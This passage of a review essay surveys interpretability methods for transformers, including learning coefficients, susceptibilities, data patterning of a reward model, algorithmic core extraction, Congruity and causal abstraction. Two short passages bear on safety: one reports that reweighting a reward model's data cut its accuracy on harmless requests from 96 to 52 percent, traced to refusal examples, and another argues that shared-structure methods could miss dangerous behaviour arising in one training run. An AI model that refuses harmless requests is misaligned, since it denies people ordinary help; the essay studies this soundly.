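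A change in λ also doesn't show what the network has learned. An increase of 10 could come from a new circuit for matching brackets or from a few more memorised phrases. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who use the theory themselves, agree in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that these measurements alone can't show which computation a change reflects.

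Restricted versions of the coefficient partly answer this objection. Researchers can vary only the weights of a single component, or measure the loss on a chosen kind of data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied both restrictions to the same kind of two-layer model. The attention heads had similar coefficients early in training and then diverged. By the end, heads with simple algorithms, such as induction and bracket matching, had lower values than heads that had memorised common word sequences. Researchers could use the coefficients to see which heads were complicated and when they became so, but they still needed ablations to find out what each head did.

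### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, went further and measured how each head relates to each token. Suppose we sample many small changes to one head's weights. For each sample, we record the rise in overall loss, φ, and the loss ℓ on one particular token in its context. The susceptibility is

$$\chi = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell - L\big)$$

where L is the overall loss. After the researchers subtract an average for each head, a negative value means that changes that damage the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token. The same number measures how φ would begin to respond if the training data contained slightly more of this token, so researchers can estimate the response without retraining.

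Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 16 heads of the three-million-parameter model and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern, which all the heads shared, reflected where words begin and end. It explained 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The next pattern explained less than 2 percent in each layer, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other 11. This happened in all four models they trained from different random starts. They already knew the circuit from earlier ablations, so this was a good test of the method. Someone without that knowledge might not have investigated such a small pattern.

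In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They grouped 780,000 tokens by how the model's attention heads responded to them and found 510 clusters, most of which seemed to have a clear theme. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting, so the clusters reflect more than which token it is. About half the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features from a related model. The clusters also stayed coherent in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a new search in those models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. One explanation they suggest is that sampling may be harder in larger models.

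These responses are estimates from samples around one set of weights. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens when training continues, or whether a second run would give the same response. The best evidence on real training comes from using susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that produces a desired change. *Patterning* (2026) introduced this approach with small transformers and synthetic tasks.

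*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) then applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training examples affected this bias, reweighted the examples to reduce it, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent when the worse answer was longer or more formatted, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent when the better answer was longer or more formatted. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

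As a serious side effect, accuracy on harmless requests that a model ought to answer fell from 96 to 52 percent in the easy cases. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. The work is a practical success, but it explains the training data more than the network, because they measured how the losses of the whole model responded rather than how its components did, and the same weights also reduced the bias in models with two billion and 27 billion parameters.

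### Doubts about large models

All these results depend on the sampler, and nobody has proved that it converges for neural networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. Larger problems usually have no known answer to check against. The experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also needed their settings tuned before the sampler was numerically stable. Susceptibilities require a separate set of samples for each component, which Baker and colleagues consider the main obstacle to larger models.

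Ji and colleagues ran the most direct test at scale, on Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They used ablation and patching to find a circuit for closing brackets, consisting of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs, and then estimated a learning coefficient for every component. At the end of training, ablating components with higher coefficients tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

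Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the solution that training found. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull. They therefore accepted only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged. Within that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and at a typical setting the higher-order terms changed the estimate by about 0.03 percent. Curvature alone would have given practically the same answer, although the main reason to use the learning coefficient is that it handles cases where curvature fails.

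The count also had no natural cutoff, because the curvatures ranged continuously from large to small. The number of parameters that mattered kept growing as Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold. At one low threshold, changes in the count during training followed changes in the effect of ablation moderately well for the 118 components outside the circuit, with a typical correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that the circuit's components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that already mattered, which doesn't add to the count.

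## The view that invariants are enough: structure shared by separately trained networks

Conserved quantities and learning coefficients don't show what a network computes. Another way to look for invariants is to train several networks on the same task and keep only what they have in common. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) argues for this approach. Training scores a network only on its outputs, so many sets of weights can do the same job. A researcher who works out the wiring of one network may therefore be describing features that arose by chance in one training run. An explanation meant to hold for language models in general should rest on what equivalent networks share.

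Engineers have an exact version of this idea for linear systems, in which an input drives a hidden state and the state produces an output. Removing the parts of the state that the input can't reach, or that never affect the output, leaves the smallest system with the same behaviour, and any two such systems are identical up to a change of coordinates. Their eigenvalues are invariants because they don't depend on the coordinates. No such theorem applies to transformers, which aren't linear, but researchers can still search a layer for the directions that inputs drive and outputs depend on. Schiffman calls the resulting subspace an algorithmic core if it is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs in separately trained networks.

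### Extracting a core

The method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), works as follows:

1. Choose a task, a layer and one or more outputs to explain, such as the logits of the possible answers. Run the network on many inputs and save the layer's activations, minus their average, as the rows of a matrix H.
2. Use backward passes to find how sensitive each output is to each activation on each input. These gradients are the rows of a second matrix, J.
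3. Calculate the singular value decomposition $HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, which sorts the patterns in the product from strongest to weakest.
4. Keep the first r columns of U and multiply them by Hᵀ to get r directions in activation space. These directions span the candidate core.
5. Ablate. The core is sufficient if the network still does the task when only the core's part of the activation remains, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when that part is removed.
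6. Fit a matrix A that describes how the core's state changes from one step of the task to the next, and read its eigenvalues.

Each entry of HJᵀ is a change in activation multiplied by a gradient, as in attribution patching. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 units along one direction, and each unit changes the output by 0.01. Along a second direction they vary by 1 unit, and each unit changes the output by 1. The products are 0.1 and 1, so ACE ranks the second direction higher. Principal component analysis, which uses only the variation, would rank the first higher.

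Like ACE, the Local Interaction Basis combined activations with gradients, but it was meant to describe everything a layer passes on. ACE keeps only what matters for one task, which is much easier. ACE ranks directions without ablation, so the tests in step 5 are independent checks that a candidate can fail. They are a little less independent where Schiffman used ablation to choose r, as in the experiments on modular addition and indirect objects.

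### A four-state chain

In the simplest experiment, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different random starts to predict the next token in a Markov chain, a sequence in which each token depends only on the one before it. The chain has four tokens. The next token repeats the current one with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves one place round a fixed cycle. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75 percent, from always guessing a repeat, and chance is 25 percent. All three transformers reached 74.8 percent, although their weights had almost nothing in common.

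In each network, ACE found a core of three dimensions out of 64. Accuracy stayed at 74.8 percent with only the core, and fell to between 23.7 and 26.1 percent without it. One would hope for three dimensions, because any three of four probabilities that add up to 1 determine the fourth. The cores lay at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another, so directions found in one network would be useless in another. But a linear change of coordinates turned one core's activations into another's almost exactly.

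Random subspaces also show some of that agreement. Canonical correlations measure how closely the best-matching directions in two subspaces track each other across inputs, and each pair of three-dimensional subspaces has three. In a larger set of 12 networks, random subspaces averaged 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two. Only the third clearly separated the cores (0.95) from the random subspaces (0.16).

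The matrix A predicted the core's state at each token from its state at the previous one. In all three networks, two of its eigenvalues were 0.75 ± 0.25i, exactly as in the true chain. The third was 0.51, 0.49 or 0.48, close to the true value of 0.5. The complex pair represents a rotation of about 18 degrees and some shrinkage at each step, as knowledge of the current token moves round the cycle and fades.

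This match is weaker evidence about the network's computation than it looks, because the tokens themselves follow the chain. Any clean three-dimensional record of the current token would give a matrix with these eigenvalues, even in a network that never used the record. The evidence that this network does use it comes from the ablations.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. Small transformers that learn it usually show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, starts to get new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and worked out by hand how it computed the rest.

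The network turns each number into an angle. With the simplest frequency, 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 20 becomes 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3, which is one full turn and 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7. The network stores angles as sines and cosines, so it has to add them with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency. The attention and MLP layers do this part. The output matrices then give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

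With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong answer, 1 compared with 0.998. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one of them usually scores poorly on others. The sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with this sum, the loss on new examples fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

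This is probably as complete as any explanation of a trained transformer, but someone had to think of looking for sines and cosines. Multiplication shows how hard such a guess can be. Researchers who analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime found every frequency in use and no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Multiplication can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and reading off the fifth power, which is 5. When the analysis used waves that follow the exponents instead of the numbers, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network turned out to be adding exponents.

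To find the rotations without guessing them, Schiffman used three two-layer transformers that added modulo 53. The matrix A now had to map the core's average activation for each answer to its average for the next answer up. A rotation's eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, at distance 1 from zero. Before grokking, the fitted eigenvalues were scattered inside the circle and the candidate cores failed the ablation tests. At grokking, around epoch 800, the eigenvalues jumped onto the circle and the cores passed the tests.

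Sines and cosines aren't built into the fitting, so it is an advance on the hand analysis. It still requires some guesswork, because Schiffman had to choose "add 1" as the step to fit. That choice is natural for addition. For a multiplication network, the useful step would presumably be "multiply by 3" or something similar, and a researcher who didn't know that could still miss the pattern.

### Cores that grow

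Schiffman kept training the networks to epoch 20,000, although they were already getting everything right at epoch 800. The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with weight decay on, but stayed small if it was turned off soon after grokking. As the cores grew, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed. More dimensions had to be removed to stop the network from doing the task, because it was computing the same sum at more and more frequencies.

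A penalty on large weights can make a network more complicated because it applies to the squares of the weights, which favours spreading the signal over many frequencies. If the network needs a total signal of 1 and all frequencies contribute equally, one frequency of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten of strength 0.1 incur a penalty of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. Schiffman's theory also predicts that networks with more frequencies available will grok sooner, and runs with moduli from 31 to 101 fit that prediction well. Nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies were in use by the end of training. But that count adds little evidence, because once a core has close to 52 dimensions, a linear map that shifts 53 averages round by one exists almost whatever the averages are, and it has to have these eigenvalues. The evidence that the number of necessary dimensions grows comes from ablation and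 doesn't have this problem.

This growth makes it harder to interpret a network through its invariants, because the core that is both necessary and sufficient more than triples in size between epochs 800 and 20,000 while the network's answers stay the same. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay soon after a network has learned its task, to keep the core compact. That is practical for people who train small networks, but it is little help to someone who has to interpret a finished model.

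The frequencies and their number also differed from run to run. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that one-layer transformers use only a few frequencies while one-layer networks without attention use all of them, and that changing the training settings can change the circuit. So the eigenvalues, which were invariants for the Markov chain, are not invariants here. The runs are alike in the looser sense that they all add by rotating. According to *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, such networks do reach one algorithmic and geometric solution whatever their architecture, random start or settings, but seeing this requires comparing the shapes their activations form, not just individual features. Researchers still disagree about the right description of these networks.

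### Agreement in six language models

Schiffman then applied ACE to six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. The score was the total logit of "are" and "were" minus that of "is" and "was". The core was a single direction in every model.

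The table gives the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a random plural subject than after a random singular one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model always gets grammatical number backwards. Flipping the core means reflecting the activation about its average along that direction.

| Model | Unchanged | Only the core | Core removed | Core flipped |
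|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The models did better with only the core than with everything, and worse than chance without the core. The prompts probably explain both results, because the distracting noun always had the opposite number to the subject. Any information about number outside the core may therefore have come largely from the wrong noun.

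Flipping the core while a model wrote freely produced sentences such as "all men is created equal". The errors also affected "has" and "have", which weren't in the score, so the direction seems to represent grammatical number and not just a preference among four verbs. The prompts also fell in a similar order along each of the six models' directions, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation was inevitable because each direction separates singular from plural, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number.

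In all six models, the core was in the last eighth of the layers, and in GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2 it was at the very end. By then the model has already identified which noun is the subject. The core therefore shows where the answer is stored and lets researchers change it, but it doesn't show how the model found the subject among the other nouns. A simpler method, subtracting the average activation on singular prompts from the average on plural ones, gives nearly the same direction.

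### Indirect objects

Finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" takes several steps. At the final token of the sentence, Schiffman found a core of 7 to 21 dimensions in each model that was sufficient for the task, and flipping it reversed the answer. But removing the core reduced performance only slightly in most of the models, so it can't have been their only route to the answer.

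Schiffman therefore extracted cores at two places, the repeated name and the final token. A total of 6 to 51 dimensions was enough both to preserve the behaviour and to reverse it, while making the model fail took 16 to 143. On sentences and names not used in the extraction, keeping only the two cores held performance above 0.99 on the same scale as before, and flipping either one pushed it below 0.07. Removing both left it between 0.53 and 0.69. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

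Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the core at the final token from the core at the repeated name. Schiffman then tested it on an intervention not used in the fitting, replacing the core at the repeated name with its state from a partner sentence in which Mary does the giving. The matrix predicted 61 to 87 percent of the resulting change at the final token. A matrix carried over from another model, using a linear translation between the two models' cores, predicted 60 percent on average, compared with 77 percent for the model's own matrix and about zero for a carried matrix with a scrambled translation.

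The design of the prompts guarantees part of this. The two sentences in a pair differ only at the repeated name, so any model that answers both correctly has to carry information from that name to the end of the sentence. The prompts don't guarantee that this information fits into a few dozen dimensions, or that it changes in nearly the same way in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, so those are findings about the models. They describe the information being carried but not the parts that carry it, and finding out which heads detect the repetition would still require the circuit.

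### A test for a shared interpretation

Comparing cores requires a researcher to extract one from each network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether one can tell that two networks work in the same way before anybody has interpreted either. By their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their test, called Congruity, uses a sample:

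1. Find the components of each network that don't matter for the task, for example by attribution patching.
2. Make variants of each network by ablating or altering those components. The variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2. Measure how well a linear map can predict one variant's activations from another's, in both directions. Record a 1 if the two siblings are at least as similar to each other as the first of them is to the outsider, and a 0 otherwise.
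4. Do the same with two variants of network 2 and one of network 1. Repeat both comparisons n times and add up the results to get s.

The score is

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, a sibling should be closer than an outsider in about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If siblings are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. With n = 100 and siblings closer in 190 of the 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

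To check the test, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose interpretations they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list before checking it. The other two look for duplicates, one of them by counting how many entries are smaller than each number. A compiler turned each program into a transformer. Sun and Toneva then trained 100 more transformers to match each compiled one under interventions. These had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so it was almost impossible to tell from their answers which program they followed.

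Congruity was high between networks that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test therefore identified the broad families as well as the individual programs. However, researchers had forced these networks to follow tidy programs, which ordinary training doesn't do.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds relating the similarity of two networks' activations to the equivalence of their interpretations. If the interpretations are close, the activations can't differ much. The converse guarantee weakens as the interpretations get more abstract, because an abstract description fits many very different networks. This limits anyone who wants a short description, since short descriptions tend to be abstract.

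### GPT-2 and Pythia

The test would be most useful if it let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. There was already some reason to expect this to work. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia family includes models of different sizes, with copies saved throughout training. On the indirect-object task, individual heads took on functions and lost them again, sometimes late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. It was also similar in small and large models, although the larger ones used more components.

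However, the algorithm differed slightly from the one in GPT-2. One type of head suppresses the right name in GPT-2 Small but the wrong name in Pythia, where it therefore helps with the task. Both names are already strong candidates when the information reaches these heads in Pythia, and the heads suppress whichever name has appeared more often.

Sun and Toneva used this difference as a test case. They made ten variants of each model by patching heads outside the circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. They conclude that, on this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. This would save researchers a great deal of work, because the test needs only a list of unimportant components, not a full circuit for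 the large model.

Two of the scores don't fit the pattern, because Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva can only suggest that some of the heads that copy names might be similar. It is also unclear how high a score has to be to indicate similarity. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names parts of speech. As they expected, closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation scored higher than other tokens, but the average over all tokens was already 0.48, which is higher than the 0.43 between two different ways of checking whether a list is sorted.

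EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers would be. If the largest model in a family had learned a new method that the small ones couldn't carry out, the test should give a low score, but someone would then have to interpret the large model itself. The tasks that matter most in a large model are often ones that small models can't do.

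### How much the networks share

Schiffman's results suggest that GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen solve the indirect-object task similarly, while Sun and Toneva's suggest that GPT-2 and Pythia solve it differently. Both could be right, because none of Schiffman's six models is from the Pythia family, and the cores record what information reaches the end of the sentence, which could be the same whether a head promotes Mary or suppresses John. An obvious next experiment is to extract cores from Pythia. If they matched GPT-2's, the two networks would be equivalent by one method and different by the other, and researchers would have to decide which differences matter.

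Modular addition probably already gives an example of this. Suppose two networks add by rotation but use different frequencies. Across all inputs, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so a linear map can't turn one network's main activations into the other's, and Congruity would probably be low. Most people would still say the two networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva accept that the level at which their test compares interpretations depends entirely on the alterations used to make the variants. So the invariants depend on what the researcher has decided to count as equivalent, as well as on the networks.

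Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of algorithmic cores. Schiffman posted the first version of *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* in February 2026, and the code is public. The indirect-object results may have had the least scrutiny, since the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 doesn't mention them. A related paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), reports that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a new random start, many individual features don't reappear, but the subspaces they span do. This supports looking at subspaces before single directions, although the researchers retrained the autoencoder, not the network it describes.

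ACE takes little computation. Schiffman ran the small experiments on a laptop and the indirect-object ones on rented graphics processors, without interpreting any weights. A person has to choose a task, write paired prompts and define a score, all of which require a precise question about the model in advance. Schiffman acknowledges that there is no systematic way yet to do this for a model with many abilities, and that showing a subspace is necessary, sufficient and controllable does not fully explain a mechanism. The agreement and indirect-object tasks are also unusually convenient, because each has two possible answers and one is obviously right.

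Keeping only what networks share can also hide safety problems. Suppose a developer trains five models and one of them happens to learn dangerous behaviour on some rare kind of request. All five might still have the same cores for every task anyone has tested. Because the dangerous behaviour arose in only one training run, a method that keeps only shared structure would discard it, even though it is what the developer most needs to know about that model.

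## The view that a higher-level description is enough

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people should study AI starting from its large-scale properties instead of its neurons and circuits. They compare this to how meteorologists predict tomorrow's weather from temperature, pressure and wind without tracking individual molecules.

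### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott think modern AI models are complex systems, by which they mean systems with a huge number of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that appear only at a large scale, so scientists describe them at that scale. Biologists don't start from subatomic particles, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributes.

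They also argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, and that if a paragraph captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. This argument is convincing about a model's behaviour as a whole but weaker against circuits, because a circuit only has to explain one behaviour, and nobody claims that GPT-2 Small needs all 124 million parameters to finish a sentence about Mary and John.

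Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, so they know why pressure is a useful quantity and when it stops being one. Nobody has an equivalent derivation for neural networks, so the comparison with weather is incomplete. People on AI safety forums make a more modest comparison with Newtonian mechanics, an approximation that works for most practical purposes. AI researchers could likewise look for regularities in how models behave, test whether these predict the results of new experiments, and keep the ones that do. They wouldn't need a theory connecting the levels, but they also wouldn't know in advance where a rule would fail, just as physicists used Newton's laws for about two centuries before finding out where those laws fail.

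Any short description of a model has trouble with rare inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise this objection to mechanistic explanations, which they say compress a model and lose the edge cases, where the risks often are. But a high-level description also compresses the model, usually more severely, so the objection applies at least as strongly to the approach they recommend.

### Causal abstraction

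The theory of causal abstraction gives a test for whether a high-level description is correct. It compares the network with a simple high-level model, which is an algorithm with a few named variables. An alignment map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the high-level model:

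$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here x is an input, i is an intervention such as fixing some activations, 𝓛 is the network, and 𝓗 is the high-level model. The two have to agree under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs match, and otherwise one of them is 1. The alignment map turns this pair of neurons into one variable, which is true when the two neurons have equal values.

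According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), simplifications like this consist of three operations, and simplifying the small network requires all three. The map merges two neurons into one variable. It also merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "false", so a reader of the high-level model can't tell which input was larger. Finally, it leaves the network's second hidden layer out of the high-level model.

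Causal abstraction has several related definitions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report no consensus on which one suits which situation. The choice matters because almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the definition allows any alignment map. Philosophers had already met this problem when they asked what it takes for a brain to carry out a computation. Some proposed that a mapping from states of the brain to states of the computation is enough, and critics replied that such mappings are far too easy to find.

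### Swapping hidden states

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and we suspect that it adds x and y first, then z. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses this example to explain interchange interventions, a form of patching in which a high-level model predicts the result.

If the hypothesis is right, some place in the network holds x + y. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation there, which should represent 9. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at that place with the saved one. The high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, so an output of 12 supports the hypothesis.

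One success isn't much evidence. If the activation held y + z instead, the answer would be 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held x + z, the answer would be 2 + 10. Taking the activation from (5, 2, 9) separates the three possibilities, which then predict 10, 12 and 16. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

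$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output} = \text{high-level model's output}\big]$$

In this formula, b is the base input, which receives the saved activation, and s is the source input, which supplies it. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. For language models, researchers can test only a sample of the pairs.

A network can get every answer right and still have an imperfect IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, built one that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are true (1 rather than 0). Its two hidden neurons are

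$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. If h₁ stood for the first input and h₂ for the second, then taking h₁ from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1) should give "true". The sum is only 0.95, so the output is "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which makes the IIA 81.25 percent.

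Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on the swaps, and a single training step raised the IIA to 100 percent. A developer could use this method to build a chosen algorithm into a network instead of searching for one afterwards, much as weight-sparse training builds in small circuits. But the developer has to know the algorithm in advance, and people mostly use neural networks for tasks where they don't know one.

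In networks not trained this way, the match is usually partial. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues gave networks a hard test of logical relations between sentences, with answers generated by a known algorithm. A network based on BERT, an early transformer language model, got 88 percent right and partly matched the algorithm's structure. An older kind of network got 46 percent right and showed no match.

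### Learning which directions to swap

Early versions of the method assigned each variable to its own group of neurons, which can make a correct description look wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees. Each hidden neuron holds a mixture of both inputs, so swapping one neuron gives the wrong result. If we rotate the activations back before swapping, every swap gives the right result.

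Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation by gradient descent:

1. Propose a high-level model, choose a place in the network, and decide how many dimensions each variable should have there.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, replace the chosen dimensions of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
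3. Finish the run on the base input with the new vector and compare the output with the high-level model's prediction.
4. Adjust R to reduce the difference, leaving the network's own parameters alone, and repeat with other pairs.

If h_b and h_s are the two activation vectors, the swap in step 2 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((1 - m) \circ R h_b + m \circ R h_s\big)$$

where m is 1 for the chosen dimensions and 0 for the rest, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The result is a subspace of the activations that stands for the variable, and a reader can ignore everything outside it. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two small tasks and reached an IIA of 100 percent on both.

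### Two variables in a seven-billion-parameter model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. They used a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Alpaca had to say "yes" if an amount of money fell within a stated range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and "no" otherwise. It was right 85 percent of the time.

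They proposed four high-level models. All four would answer every question correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at correct answers.

| High-level model | What its intermediate variables hold | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 |
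| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 |

Suppose the amount is 0.50 and the range is 1.30 to 8.55, so the answer is "no". If we swap in the value of the "above the lower limit" variable from a question where it was true, both boundary models predict "yes", because 0.50 is also below the upper limit. Alpaca usually did switch to "yes". The two boundary models are compatible, since one only adds detail to the other. The other two models' scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random rotation already gives them about 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for the boundary models.

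Each variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions at its location. The directions also transferred to new questions. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation using a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and it worked equally well for 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The rotation lost little accuracy when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

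These transfer tests are the best evidence in the study. When Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a network of the same design with random, untrained weights, they found alignments with an IIA of up to 69 percent, although the network couldn't do the task. Always guessing the most common label would score 66 percent. The IIA of these accidental alignments fell to zero in the transfer tests.

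The description is much less reliable outside the conditions of the experiment. Wu and colleagues used only ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ones. Someone using the two variables to predict its answers for a range 50 cents wide would wrongly expect it to do well. The description doesn't explain the mistakes on ordinary ranges either, because nothing in the high-level model could produce them. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was still 0.71, in much the same places in the network, so the variables may have been present while something else went wrong.

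### Someone has to propose the algorithm

DAS can find where a variable is, but a person has to decide what the variable is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". It works well when there are few candidates. For GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers five possible states at each layer: the network has added nothing yet, one of the three pairs, or all three numbers. Even here, the candidates can be only partly faithful to the network, and nobody could write a similar list for a task like summarising a contract.

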